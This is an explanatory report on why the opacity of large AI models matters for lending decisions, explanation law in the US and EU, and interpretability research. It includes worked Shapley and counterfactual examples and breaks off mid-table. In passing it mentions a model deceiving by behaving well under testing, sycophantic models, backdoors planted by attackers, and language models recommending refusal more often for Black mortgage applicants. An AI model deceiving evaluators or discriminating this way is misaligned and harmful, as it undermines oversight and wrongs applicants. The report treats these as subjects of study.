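# Why the opacity of large AI models matters for high-stakes use, legal acceptance and detecting tampering

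## What it means for an AI model to be opaque, and why that is said to matter

An AI model is opaque when nobody can trace its outputs to reasons that a person can follow, even with full access to the model. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are opaque. Their developers can record every number they compute but still cannot explain in any detail why a given question led to a particular answer. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

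Hospitals, banks and governments want to rely on AI models, but several people who build or study AI argue that opacity stands in the way. They say it keeps models out of medicine, finance and safety-critical work, makes their decisions unacceptable in law, and lets someone tamper with a model unnoticed. Judging those arguments requires some idea of what a model consists of and why looking at it helps so little.

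### How training sets a model's weights

A large language model is a neural network, which is to say layers of small calculating units that researchers call neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and b. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Text enters the first layer as numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

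At the start the weights are random and the predictions worthless. Training consists of giving the model a stretch of real text, comparing its prediction with the token that in fact came next, and computing a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The penalty is then about 1.39; at a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69. Calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower the penalty, and the training program moves every weight a little that way:

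new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the penalty with respect to that weight

The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the answers they want. Nobody at either stage writes down a rule for how the model should reach an answer.

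In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, contrasts this opacity with ordinary software. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, he points out, it does so because a person programmed that in. Similarly, if a lender's program had a line refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, that line would be both the instruction the computer follows and the reason for the refusal. A language model has no such line. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems "are grown more than they are built", and compares developers to gardeners who choose the plant, the water and the trellis but not where each branch goes.

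Full access to a model's weights does little to explain its answers. Anyone with enough storage can download the largest open version of Qwen3.8, a Chinese model. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* guide gives its size as 2.4 trillion weights, which fill 4.9 terabytes. Reading one weight per second would take about 76,000 years, but interpreting the weights is the bigger problem. A reader could pick any weight and work out exactly what it multiplies and where the result goes, yet would have no translation of that arithmetic into terms such as "income" or "tumour". The same weight may play a part in answers about mortgages, in French grammar and in a limerick, and nothing attached to it marks which.

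### Which kinds of opacity disclosure can cure

People often call a system a black box when the only obstacle is that its owner will not show it to them. Such secrecy is one of three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), and most later writing starts from these three.

Opacity can come from secrecy, when a company or state withholds how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming it. Disclosing the system to the public, or to an auditor bound by confidentiality, removes this kind of opacity. The usual example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin classes COMPAS as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests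 that the formula itself is not too complex to follow.

Another source of opacity is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it helps them only if they learn to read it or someone with the skill reads it for them.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of the computation. She describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason. Disclosure does not remove this opacity, since experts who have downloaded Qwen's weights still cannot read the reasons for its outputs in them. This report uses "opaque" to mean this kind of opacity.

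Opacity is a matter of degree. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) follows Burrell in placing the boundary between systems that can be inspected and those that can't somewhere along a spectrum of complexity. It adds that governments widely deploy systems too complex to inspect because these perform better on images, text and other unstructured material.

### How far anyone can read the weights today

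Burrell's scheme leaves open whether opacity from scale is permanent. In *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), the philosopher Vincent Müller distinguishes standard opacity, where a system's analysts do not know what it does, from deep opacity, where they cannot possibly know what it might do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes the stronger position that language models are opaque both in practice and in principle. Results from the autumn of 2026 make the claim of opacity in principle harder to maintain, though how much harder is disputed.

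In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to each play a simple computer game, then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights and asked which game each network played. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks, but it named all four games correctly, in one case from 17,253 weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from a model running on his own computer. Each answer took 46 to 65 minutes of computation.

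The task is easier than it sounds because, as Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, the networks' inputs connected directly to squares of the game board and carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap, and he thinks a person could recognise at least three of the games from it. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair a fault in a language model with 0.8 billion weights. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra wrote Python programs to do this and did not work from the raw numbers alone.

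A failure in the same line of work is more relevant to high-stakes use. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning prone to tell users what they want to hear, but it succeeded once it could inspect the models' internal activity. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports this result and concludes from its own tests that reading weights is closer to "local arithmetic plus priors" than to tracing how a network works. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, describes it as being in its infancy. The largest open Qwen model is about 140 million times the size of the game networks, and identifying the game a network plays falls far short of explaining why it made a particular move.

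A second group of results suggests that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers long thought. Most neurons had seemed unreadable because each responded to several unrelated things. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons and so mixes them together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of a model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative responses separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of his at the interpretability company Goodfire had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-weight model. Given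 only a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

If this holds up, the parts of a language model are far easier to interpret than Burrell or Amodei had reason to believe, but each answer still depends on a great many of them at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that single neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time, but also that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A dictionary of neurons is a real advance, but it can't yet be used to explain to a borrower why a loan was refused.

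### Three things people ask for when they ask for an explanation

The borrower wants *the reason for one decision*. People need such reasons to contest decisions. The most useful form is often a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the borrower's annual income had been 5,000 higher. A bank can find this by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model, without knowing the weights. It can also use a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method imitates the model in simpler terms, but the imitation may reach the same answer in a different way. Asking a chatbot for its reasons carries a similar risk, because its account is more generated text and need not match what caused the answer.

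Interpretability researchers have mostly wanted to explain a model's whole mechanism. Amodei gives an example of a partial explanation. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates an internal pattern that represents Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers one for Austin. He wrote in 2025 that researchers had traced only a small number of such circuits and expected a single model to contain millions. Researchers have since become less ambitious. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic a year later.

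A hospital or an aviation regulator may need only evidence that the system is reliable, and testing can supply some of that without examining how the model works internally. If a model gets 1,000 independent test cases right, one can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3 percent, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. This inference holds only to the extent that future cases resemble the tested ones. Some philosophers think this sort of evidence is enough. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes the view that one can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that critics may hold machines to a double standard, since human decision-makers often cannot explain themselves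 to the level asked of a model.

Meeting one of these requests does not guarantee meeting the others. A bank could accurately explain why its model refused a loan, even if the model is bad at predicting who will default. A medical model could be right nearly every time while nobody can say why it was right about a particular patient. Much of the disagreement over opacity arises when people want one of these things and are told that another is unavailable.

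### Amodei's argument

Amodei's essay is the most prominent argument for urgency, and it uses all three meanings. Its premises are as follows.

1. A model's internal mechanisms emerge in training and nobody designs them, so nobody can say at a precise level why it makes the choices it does.
2. Without that knowledge, developers cannot fully set limits on how the model will behave or on the errors it might make.
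3. In some settings a small number of mistakes could be very harmful. Organisations therefore do not use these models in many high-stakes financial or safety-critical applications.
4. Some decisions must by law be explainable. Amodei's example is mortgage assessment, where he calls the inability to see inside a model "literally a legal blocker".
5. Capability is outrunning understanding. Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while he expected a dependable way of diagnosing problems inside advanced models within 5 to 10 years.

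He concludes that companies and researchers should speed up interpretability research, that governments should require developers to disclose their safety practices, and that export controls on chips could allow more time for that research. He openly acknowledges that Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability, since it hopes to sell to industries that especially value explanations.

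The argument about errors depends on whether testing can do what, under premise 2, only understanding can do. Amodei doubts that it can, for two reasons. Users can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards in a huge number of ways, and developers can't know that a trick exists until someone finds it. A model with a tendency to deceive might also behave well during tests; he compares testing for deception to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Both reasons are strongest for a general-purpose chatbot that strangers can prompt however they like. It is less clear that they apply to a model with one narrow task and a fixed type of input. The mortgage example is a separate argument about the reason for a single decision, and it would hold even if testing had settled every question about reliability.

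Amodei worries about misalignment, in which a model acts harmfully in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which someone gets a model to help with, say, a biological weapon. He does not discuss attackers who alter a model or its training data. That concern comes from security research, and policy writers have added it to the other two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo to the US government, mentions in a single clause that models may have "baked-in backdoors", hidden behaviours that an attacker can set off. Most of the memo is about adoption. It quotes a 2021 warning by the National Security Commission on AI that leaders will not adopt, and Congress will not fund, systems that are unpredictable or routinely fail to work as designed. The Commission's warning was about unreliable systems, and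 the memo extends it to opaque ones.

### Four claims that evidence could contradict

Stated loosely, the consequences of opacity are hard to argue with and hard to check. The versions below are strict enough to be wrong.

1. Opacity keeps large AI models out of consequential work in medicine, finance and safety-critical engineering. Approvals or routine use of opaque models for such work, on the strength of tests and outcome data, would count against this. So would evidence that the models stay out for some other reason, such as poor accuracy.
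2. The law will not accept a decision if nobody can explain how the model reached it. Statutes, regulators or courts that accept reasons worked out without any account of the mechanism would contradict this, as would important decisions for which the law requires no explanation.
3. Because nobody can read the weights, malicious changes to a model or its training data can go unnoticed. The claim fails if defenders can reliably find such changes without knowing beforehand what to look for, or can rule them out from records of who made the model and who altered it.
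4. These problems grow as models become more capable. If explanations stay as accurate and tampering as easy to detect from weaker models to stronger ones, or if both improve, the claim is false.

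## Telling a refused borrower the reasons for a credit decision

Amodei gave mortgage assessment as an example of where the law is a barrier to opaque models. US lending law is a good test of this claim because it has required lenders to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s. It does not ban opaque models, but the reasons must be the true ones, and a lender whose model leaves it unable to state them is breaking the law. Whether a lender can legally use an opaque model therefore depends largely on how well it can work out the reasons without being able to read the model.

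### What a lender must disclose and what it may leave out

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, age and other characteristics. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, covers refusals. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies to other "adverse actions", such as closing one customer's credit line.

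Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The lender cannot merely cite its internal policies or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of such a factor.

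The commentary requires much less explanation of how the model works. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give the reason as "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". It does not have to give a fixed number of reasons or use a particular method to choose them, although the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Section 1002.9 does not require the lender to reveal its formula or show that a factor causes people to default.

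The law requires only a brief statement of the reasons for one decision. It does not require a counterfactual explanation, so a lender can cite "length of residence" without telling the borrower how many years would have been enough. Any lender can list four plausible reasons in a letter, but with an opaque model it is hard to know whether they are the actual reasons for the refusal.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

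The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) states that lenders must give refused borrowers specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. A lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from doing so, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. The circular also warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This is the closest US regulators have come to the legal barrier that Amodei described.

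Many lenders explain refusals by filling in a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. A second CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned lenders that use AI against simply ticking the closest reason on the list. If an algorithm leads to a refusal because of the applicant's profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

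Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) cancelled 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025. The bureau's new leadership wanted to issue guidance only where it would reduce compliance burdens, and it was already cutting back enforcement. The bureau did not specifically criticise either circular's reading of the law.

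The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2022 circular and Circular 2023-03 on the same day, according to its own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. Secondary sources disagree on whether the 2023 circular was withdrawn. The online library of the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, lists both but marks only the 2022 one as withdrawn.

The duty to give specific reasons survives the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which both remain in force. The circulars were policy statements that by their own terms imposed no legal requirements. The main point of the 2023 circular also still applies, because under the regulation's existing notes on the sample forms, ticking the closest reason is not enough if it was not the factor actually used.

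The CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcement action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. But the law itself still applies, as Diane Thompson of the NCLC pointed out, and other federal regulators, state attorneys general and private litigants can still act.

Massachusetts acted within two months, under its own consumer protection law. In July 2025, its Attorney General's Office reported a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan lender that used algorithms to assess applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged, among other things, that Earnest had sent inaccurate and non-specific refusal notices. According to the National Law Review, it alleged that limitations in the design of Earnest's system had kept the real reasons out of the letters. If so, a lender with a perfectly readable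 model could have made the same mistake.

### Disparate impact and the 2026 rule

Discrimination law used to give US lenders a second reason to examine their models. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", also called disparate-impact liability. A practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed, say, applicants of one race. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way.

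A model can have such effects without receiving race as an input. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared a traditional statistical model of US mortgage defaults with a machine-learning model. The machine-learning model predicted better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from switching to it.

A lender can measure a gap of this kind from its decisions alone if it can estimate which group each applicant belongs to. To defend the gap, the lender has to find out which inputs produce it, how much accuracy each adds, and whether a different model would predict as well with a smaller gap. This requires systematic experiments on the model, but not reading its weights.

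The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test from 21 July 2026. The bureau argues that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and has no wording about effects, unlike the housing and employment statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects. It also says that earlier regulators relied only on committee reports from the 1970s. Opponents, including state attorneys general, replied that Congress had the employment cases in mind when it wrote the Act. They also argued that the test matters especially for automated and AI-driven lending, where intentional discrimination is hard to prove. The bureau responded to the policy objections in general that "policy cannot override the law".

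Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, which includes deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race. But a model can learn such a stand-in during training without anyone intending it. Under the bureau's reading, a lender that never checks for this has not broken the Act, so failing to check carries less legal risk than it did before.

Lenders would still be unwise to stop studying the effects of their policies. The law firm Cooley points out in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still impose disparate-impact liability. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, so the effects test still applies to Amodei's example. For credit cards and car loans, liability now depends largely on state law. Some industry groups told the bureau that lenders would have to keep studying these effects because of those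 laws.

The rule may not last either. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn it, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association. Whatever the courts decide, the duty to give reasons, set out in section 1002.9, is unaffected. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* criticizes the rule but lists that section among the provisions the bureau left unchanged.

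### How a lender computes the reasons

The reasons are easy to calculate with a traditional scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor and bases the decision on the total. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of everyone who applied. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

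These two methods can disagree. Take an invented applicant who earns 10 points for card use and 15 for payment record:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Payment record | 15 | 40 | 42 |

Although nothing about this scorecard is opaque, the order of the reasons depends on whom the lender picks for comparison. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 25 points short on payment record and 10 short on card use, so payment record comes first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 27 and 35, so card use comes first.

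More complex models add a further difficulty, because the effect of one factor can depend on another, and then no factor has points of its own. A small invented model is enough to show this:

score = 700 − 40H − 30M − 50HM − 20S

H is 1 if the applicant uses a large share of their card limit, M is 1 if they have missed a payment, and S is 1 if their credit history is short. Otherwise each is 0. The term 50HM takes off another 50 points when high card use and a missed payment occur together. An applicant with all three problems scores 560, which is 140 points below someone with none. Because the 50-point deduction depends on both H and M, any list of reasons has to divide it between them.

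The most widely used answer comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members, and Lundberg and Lee adapted the method to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), under the name SHAP. The idea is to start from a comparison applicant and switch the factors one at a time to the real applicant's values, noting how many points each switch costs. Since the cost can depend on the order of the switches, one takes the average over all possible orders. For factor i among n factors, that average is

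φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of the other factors, and |T| is the number of factors in the set. The term v(T) is the number of points lost when only the factors in T have been switched. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in T come before i. For high card use, measured against an applicant with no problems, the calculation is:

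| Factors already switched | Share of orders | Points that H then costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 40 |
| M | 1/6 | 90 |
| S | 1/6 | 40 |
| M and S | 1/3 | 90 |

The weighted average is 65. The same steps give 55 for the missed payment and 20 for the short history, and the three shares add up to the 140 lost points. In effect, the method splits the joint 50 points equally between H and M. Shapley proved that only his method satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For instance, the shares must add up to the total, and a factor that never makes a difference must get nothing.

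If the comparison is instead with an applicant whose only problem is high card use, and who therefore scores 660, the gap is 100 points. High card use accounts for none of the gap because both applicants have it. The missed payment now accounts for 80 points, regardless of the order in which the factors are added, because the joint penalty applies as soon as the missed payment is included. The short history accounts for the other 20.

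| Comparison applicant | High card use | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problems (700) | 65 | 55 | 20 |
| High card use only (660) | 0 | 80 | 20 |

High card use is the leading reason for refusal under the first comparison but does not appear on the notice under the second. The model, the applicant and the method are the same in both rows, and both calculations are correct. The regulation does not specify which comparison gives the "principal" reason, and its commentary allows comparison with either people who just passed or everybody.

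A refusal letter can omit the one change that would have secured the loan. Suppose the pass mark is 650, so a person who scores 660 is a natural example of someone who just passed. The lender's letter would give the missed payment and the short history as its reasons. But the applicant would still have been refused without the missed payment (scoring 640) or with a longer history (scoring 580). Only lower card use would have been enough on its own, raising the score to exactly 650. A counterfactual explanation would have found that change.

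Like a counterfactual explanation, the Shapley calculation only requires the lender to rerun the model on altered applications. The full calculation takes a lot of computing time, because even 20 factors form more than a million sets, so software uses a sample of the sets or, for some kinds of model, shortcuts. Some of the altered applications will describe people who could not exist, such as someone with no credit card who uses 90 percent of their card limit, and the model's scores for them may mean very little.

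### How well the tools work on real credit models

The largest public test of such tools on lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, and a Stanford team under Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. It examined tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on credit card underwriting models that ranged from simple to complex. Among other things, it tested whether the factors a tool listed for a refused applicant really drove the model's prediction. Some tools identified those factors reliably, even for complex models. But quality varied a good deal, no tool was best at everything, and much depended on how people chose and applied the tools.

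This is evidence that lenders can write lawful refusal notices even when they use an opaque model. But it covers only the kind of data lenders have used for decades, such as balances and missed payments, where each input has a definite meaning.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that popular explanation methods often produce different explanations for the same prediction. The study compared six methods on data that included a standard set of German loan applications. One of its measures is the share of top factors that two methods have in common. If one method's top four are card use, missed payments, income and debt, and another's are card use, debt, age of accounts and recent enquiries, the agreement is one half. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the study had met such disagreements in their own work. They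 had no principled way to resolve them and tended to use rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

Explanation methods can give different reasons without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things, as the two rows of the table above do. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison score among the inputs. But the law requires lenders to give *the* principal reasons, and a lender with several defensible lists can choose the least embarrassing one. It would help if regulators required lenders to fix the method and the comparison group in advance and to record both.

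### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as lending, should use inherently interpretable models, meaning ones simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Her reason is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be entirely faithful to the model it explains. If it matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a refused borrower cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

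At least for structured data with meaningful inputs, Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models predict less well. Her best-known evidence comes from lending. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it, using data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that a person could follow, which grouped the inputs into a few small scores and then combined them. She and Joanna Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that it was about as accurate as the best black boxes.

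This result comes from one competition on one modest dataset, whose inputs credit experts had already refined, so it may not hold for a lender with millions of customers and thousands of raw variables. But it does shift the burden of proof to lenders that want to use an opaque model on ordinary credit data. They should first try hard to build a readable model that performs as well, and many have probably not tried.

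Even a readable model can yield more than one list of reasons. Anybody can follow the invented score above with a pencil, but it still yields two. A readable model does let the lender tell the borrower how the score was calculated, including the extra 50 points for two problems together, rather than give an approximation.

Rudin's argument is weakest for language and images, because individual words or pixels mean little on their own, and nobody has built a scorecard that can read a business plan as well as a large language model can. Her group has developed image classifiers that justify an answer by pointing to similar parts of known examples, but a neural network still judges what is similar. This weakness hardly matters for most consumer loans, because a table of numbers contains what the lender needs, but it starts to matter when a lender wants to use a bank statement, a letter from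 an employer or a conversation.

### When a language model drafts or makes the decision

Opacity matters least when a lender decides with a scorecard and uses a language model only to write the letter. The reasons exist before the letter does, so software or a clerk can check the letter against them. The model may still replace a specific reason with fluent but vaguer wording, for example by turning "missed payment in March" into "your overall credit profile".

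A language model can also read the applicant's documents and fill in the fields that a scorecard uses. The lender can trace the refusal to a field such as "irregular income", but cannot trace what led the model to enter it. If the model has misread a bank statement, the refusal letter will accurately report the factor that the lender scored, even though that factor is false. The applicant's best protection is a reason specific enough for them to recognise the mistake.

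The methods above are harder to use if the language model itself makes the decision. The Shapley calculation requires a list of factors and a comparison value for each, but a sentence in an employer's letter such as "her contract ends in June" has no obvious neutral replacement, and deleting it may leave a suspicious gap. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same application can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A lender would have to run each altered version many times to tell whether the alteration changed the result. Asking the model for its reasons is much easier, but it is hard to establish whether those reasons are true.

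Altering applications can still reveal a lot about a model's decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave commercial language models real mortgage applications after varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusal more often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and an instruction to avoid bias largely removed the gap in approvals. The researchers didn't need access to the weights, but they had to know in advance to vary race, whereas a lender writing a refusal letter has to find the decisive factor among everything in the file.

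Regulation B does not fit well when a general-purpose chatbot makes the credit decision. It counts a system as credit scoring only if the lender has derived it from data on past borrowers and validated it statistically, and it treats everything else as "judgmental". A chatbot with an application in its prompt seems to be judgmental. For judgmental systems, the CFPB commentary requires the reasons to relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but here no person makes the decision.

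Approvals need no reasons, so a lender might use the language model only to approve applicants and pass everyone else to a human. If the human then refused an applicant, the lender would apparently still have to explain why the model had not approved them. Under the commentary, when a first stage neither approves nor refuses an application and a second stage refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages.

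## European rights to an explanation, and proving a case in court

European law gives people a broader right to reasons than US lending law does, because it covers many kinds of automated decisions, not only credit. The main source of this right is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must let the person request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

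Neither article mentions an explanation of the individual decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained, only a right to general information about how a system works. The EU's highest court disagreed in 2025.

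### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

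The company had given her little useful information. It gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty even though it had added nothing. CK challenged the City's decision in court. The Vienna court hearing her case noticed that the information she had received showed her credit standing to be very good, yet the assessment the operator used had led it to refuse her.

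That court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the formula, the data about her that went into the score, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the company had used that formula. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required all this.

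The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

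Dun & Bradstreet's system was probably opaque only because the company kept it secret, since a person could follow the arithmetic if it did weight the data equally. But the same reasoning applies to a neural network. A lender would still be breaking the law if it only sent a customer all the weights of its model. It could comply without knowing what the weights meant, provided it could truthfully describe how the customer's data affected the outcome. If it could not, it would have no defence. The ruling therefore leaves opaque models lawful but makes the firms that use them responsible for working out the explanation.

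The demanding part of the test is that the explanation must describe what was "actually applied". CK could understand the statement about equal weighting, but it did not fit the facts. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the one she had seen, the company must explain how it had reached the real one. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, so CK cannot automatically obtain the formula and other people's scores to check the explanation herself. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

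Confidential disclosure to a judge works well against secrecy, because a judge who has the scoring formula can recalculate the score and compare it with the company's letter. But if the model has billions of weights, the judge would need an expert to run it on many altered applications and see whether it behaves as the company described.

An earlier ruling against SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, closed a loophole in these rights. SCHUFA only produced scores, and banks made the lending decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank would not know how it had been calculated. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 still does not apply when a bank employee genuinely weighs the score against other evidence.

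### When two counterfactual explanations are both true

Telling CK how different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations of this kind for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better one, without anybody having to interpret the model. Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the desired output. If x is the person's actual data, f the model and y′ the desired score, it searches for the altered data x′ that minimise

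λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises altered data that still miss the desired score, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The second term measures how much x′ differs from x. Because income in euros and the number of missed payments are on different scales, the authors suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies across the population.

The invented credit score from the lending example, 700 − 40H − 30M − 50HM − 20S, shows the main difficulty. The applicant has high card use (H), a missed payment (M) and a short credit history (S), and scores 560. Suppose the pass mark is now 620.

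| Change to the application | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | Refused |
| Longer credit history | 580 | Refused |
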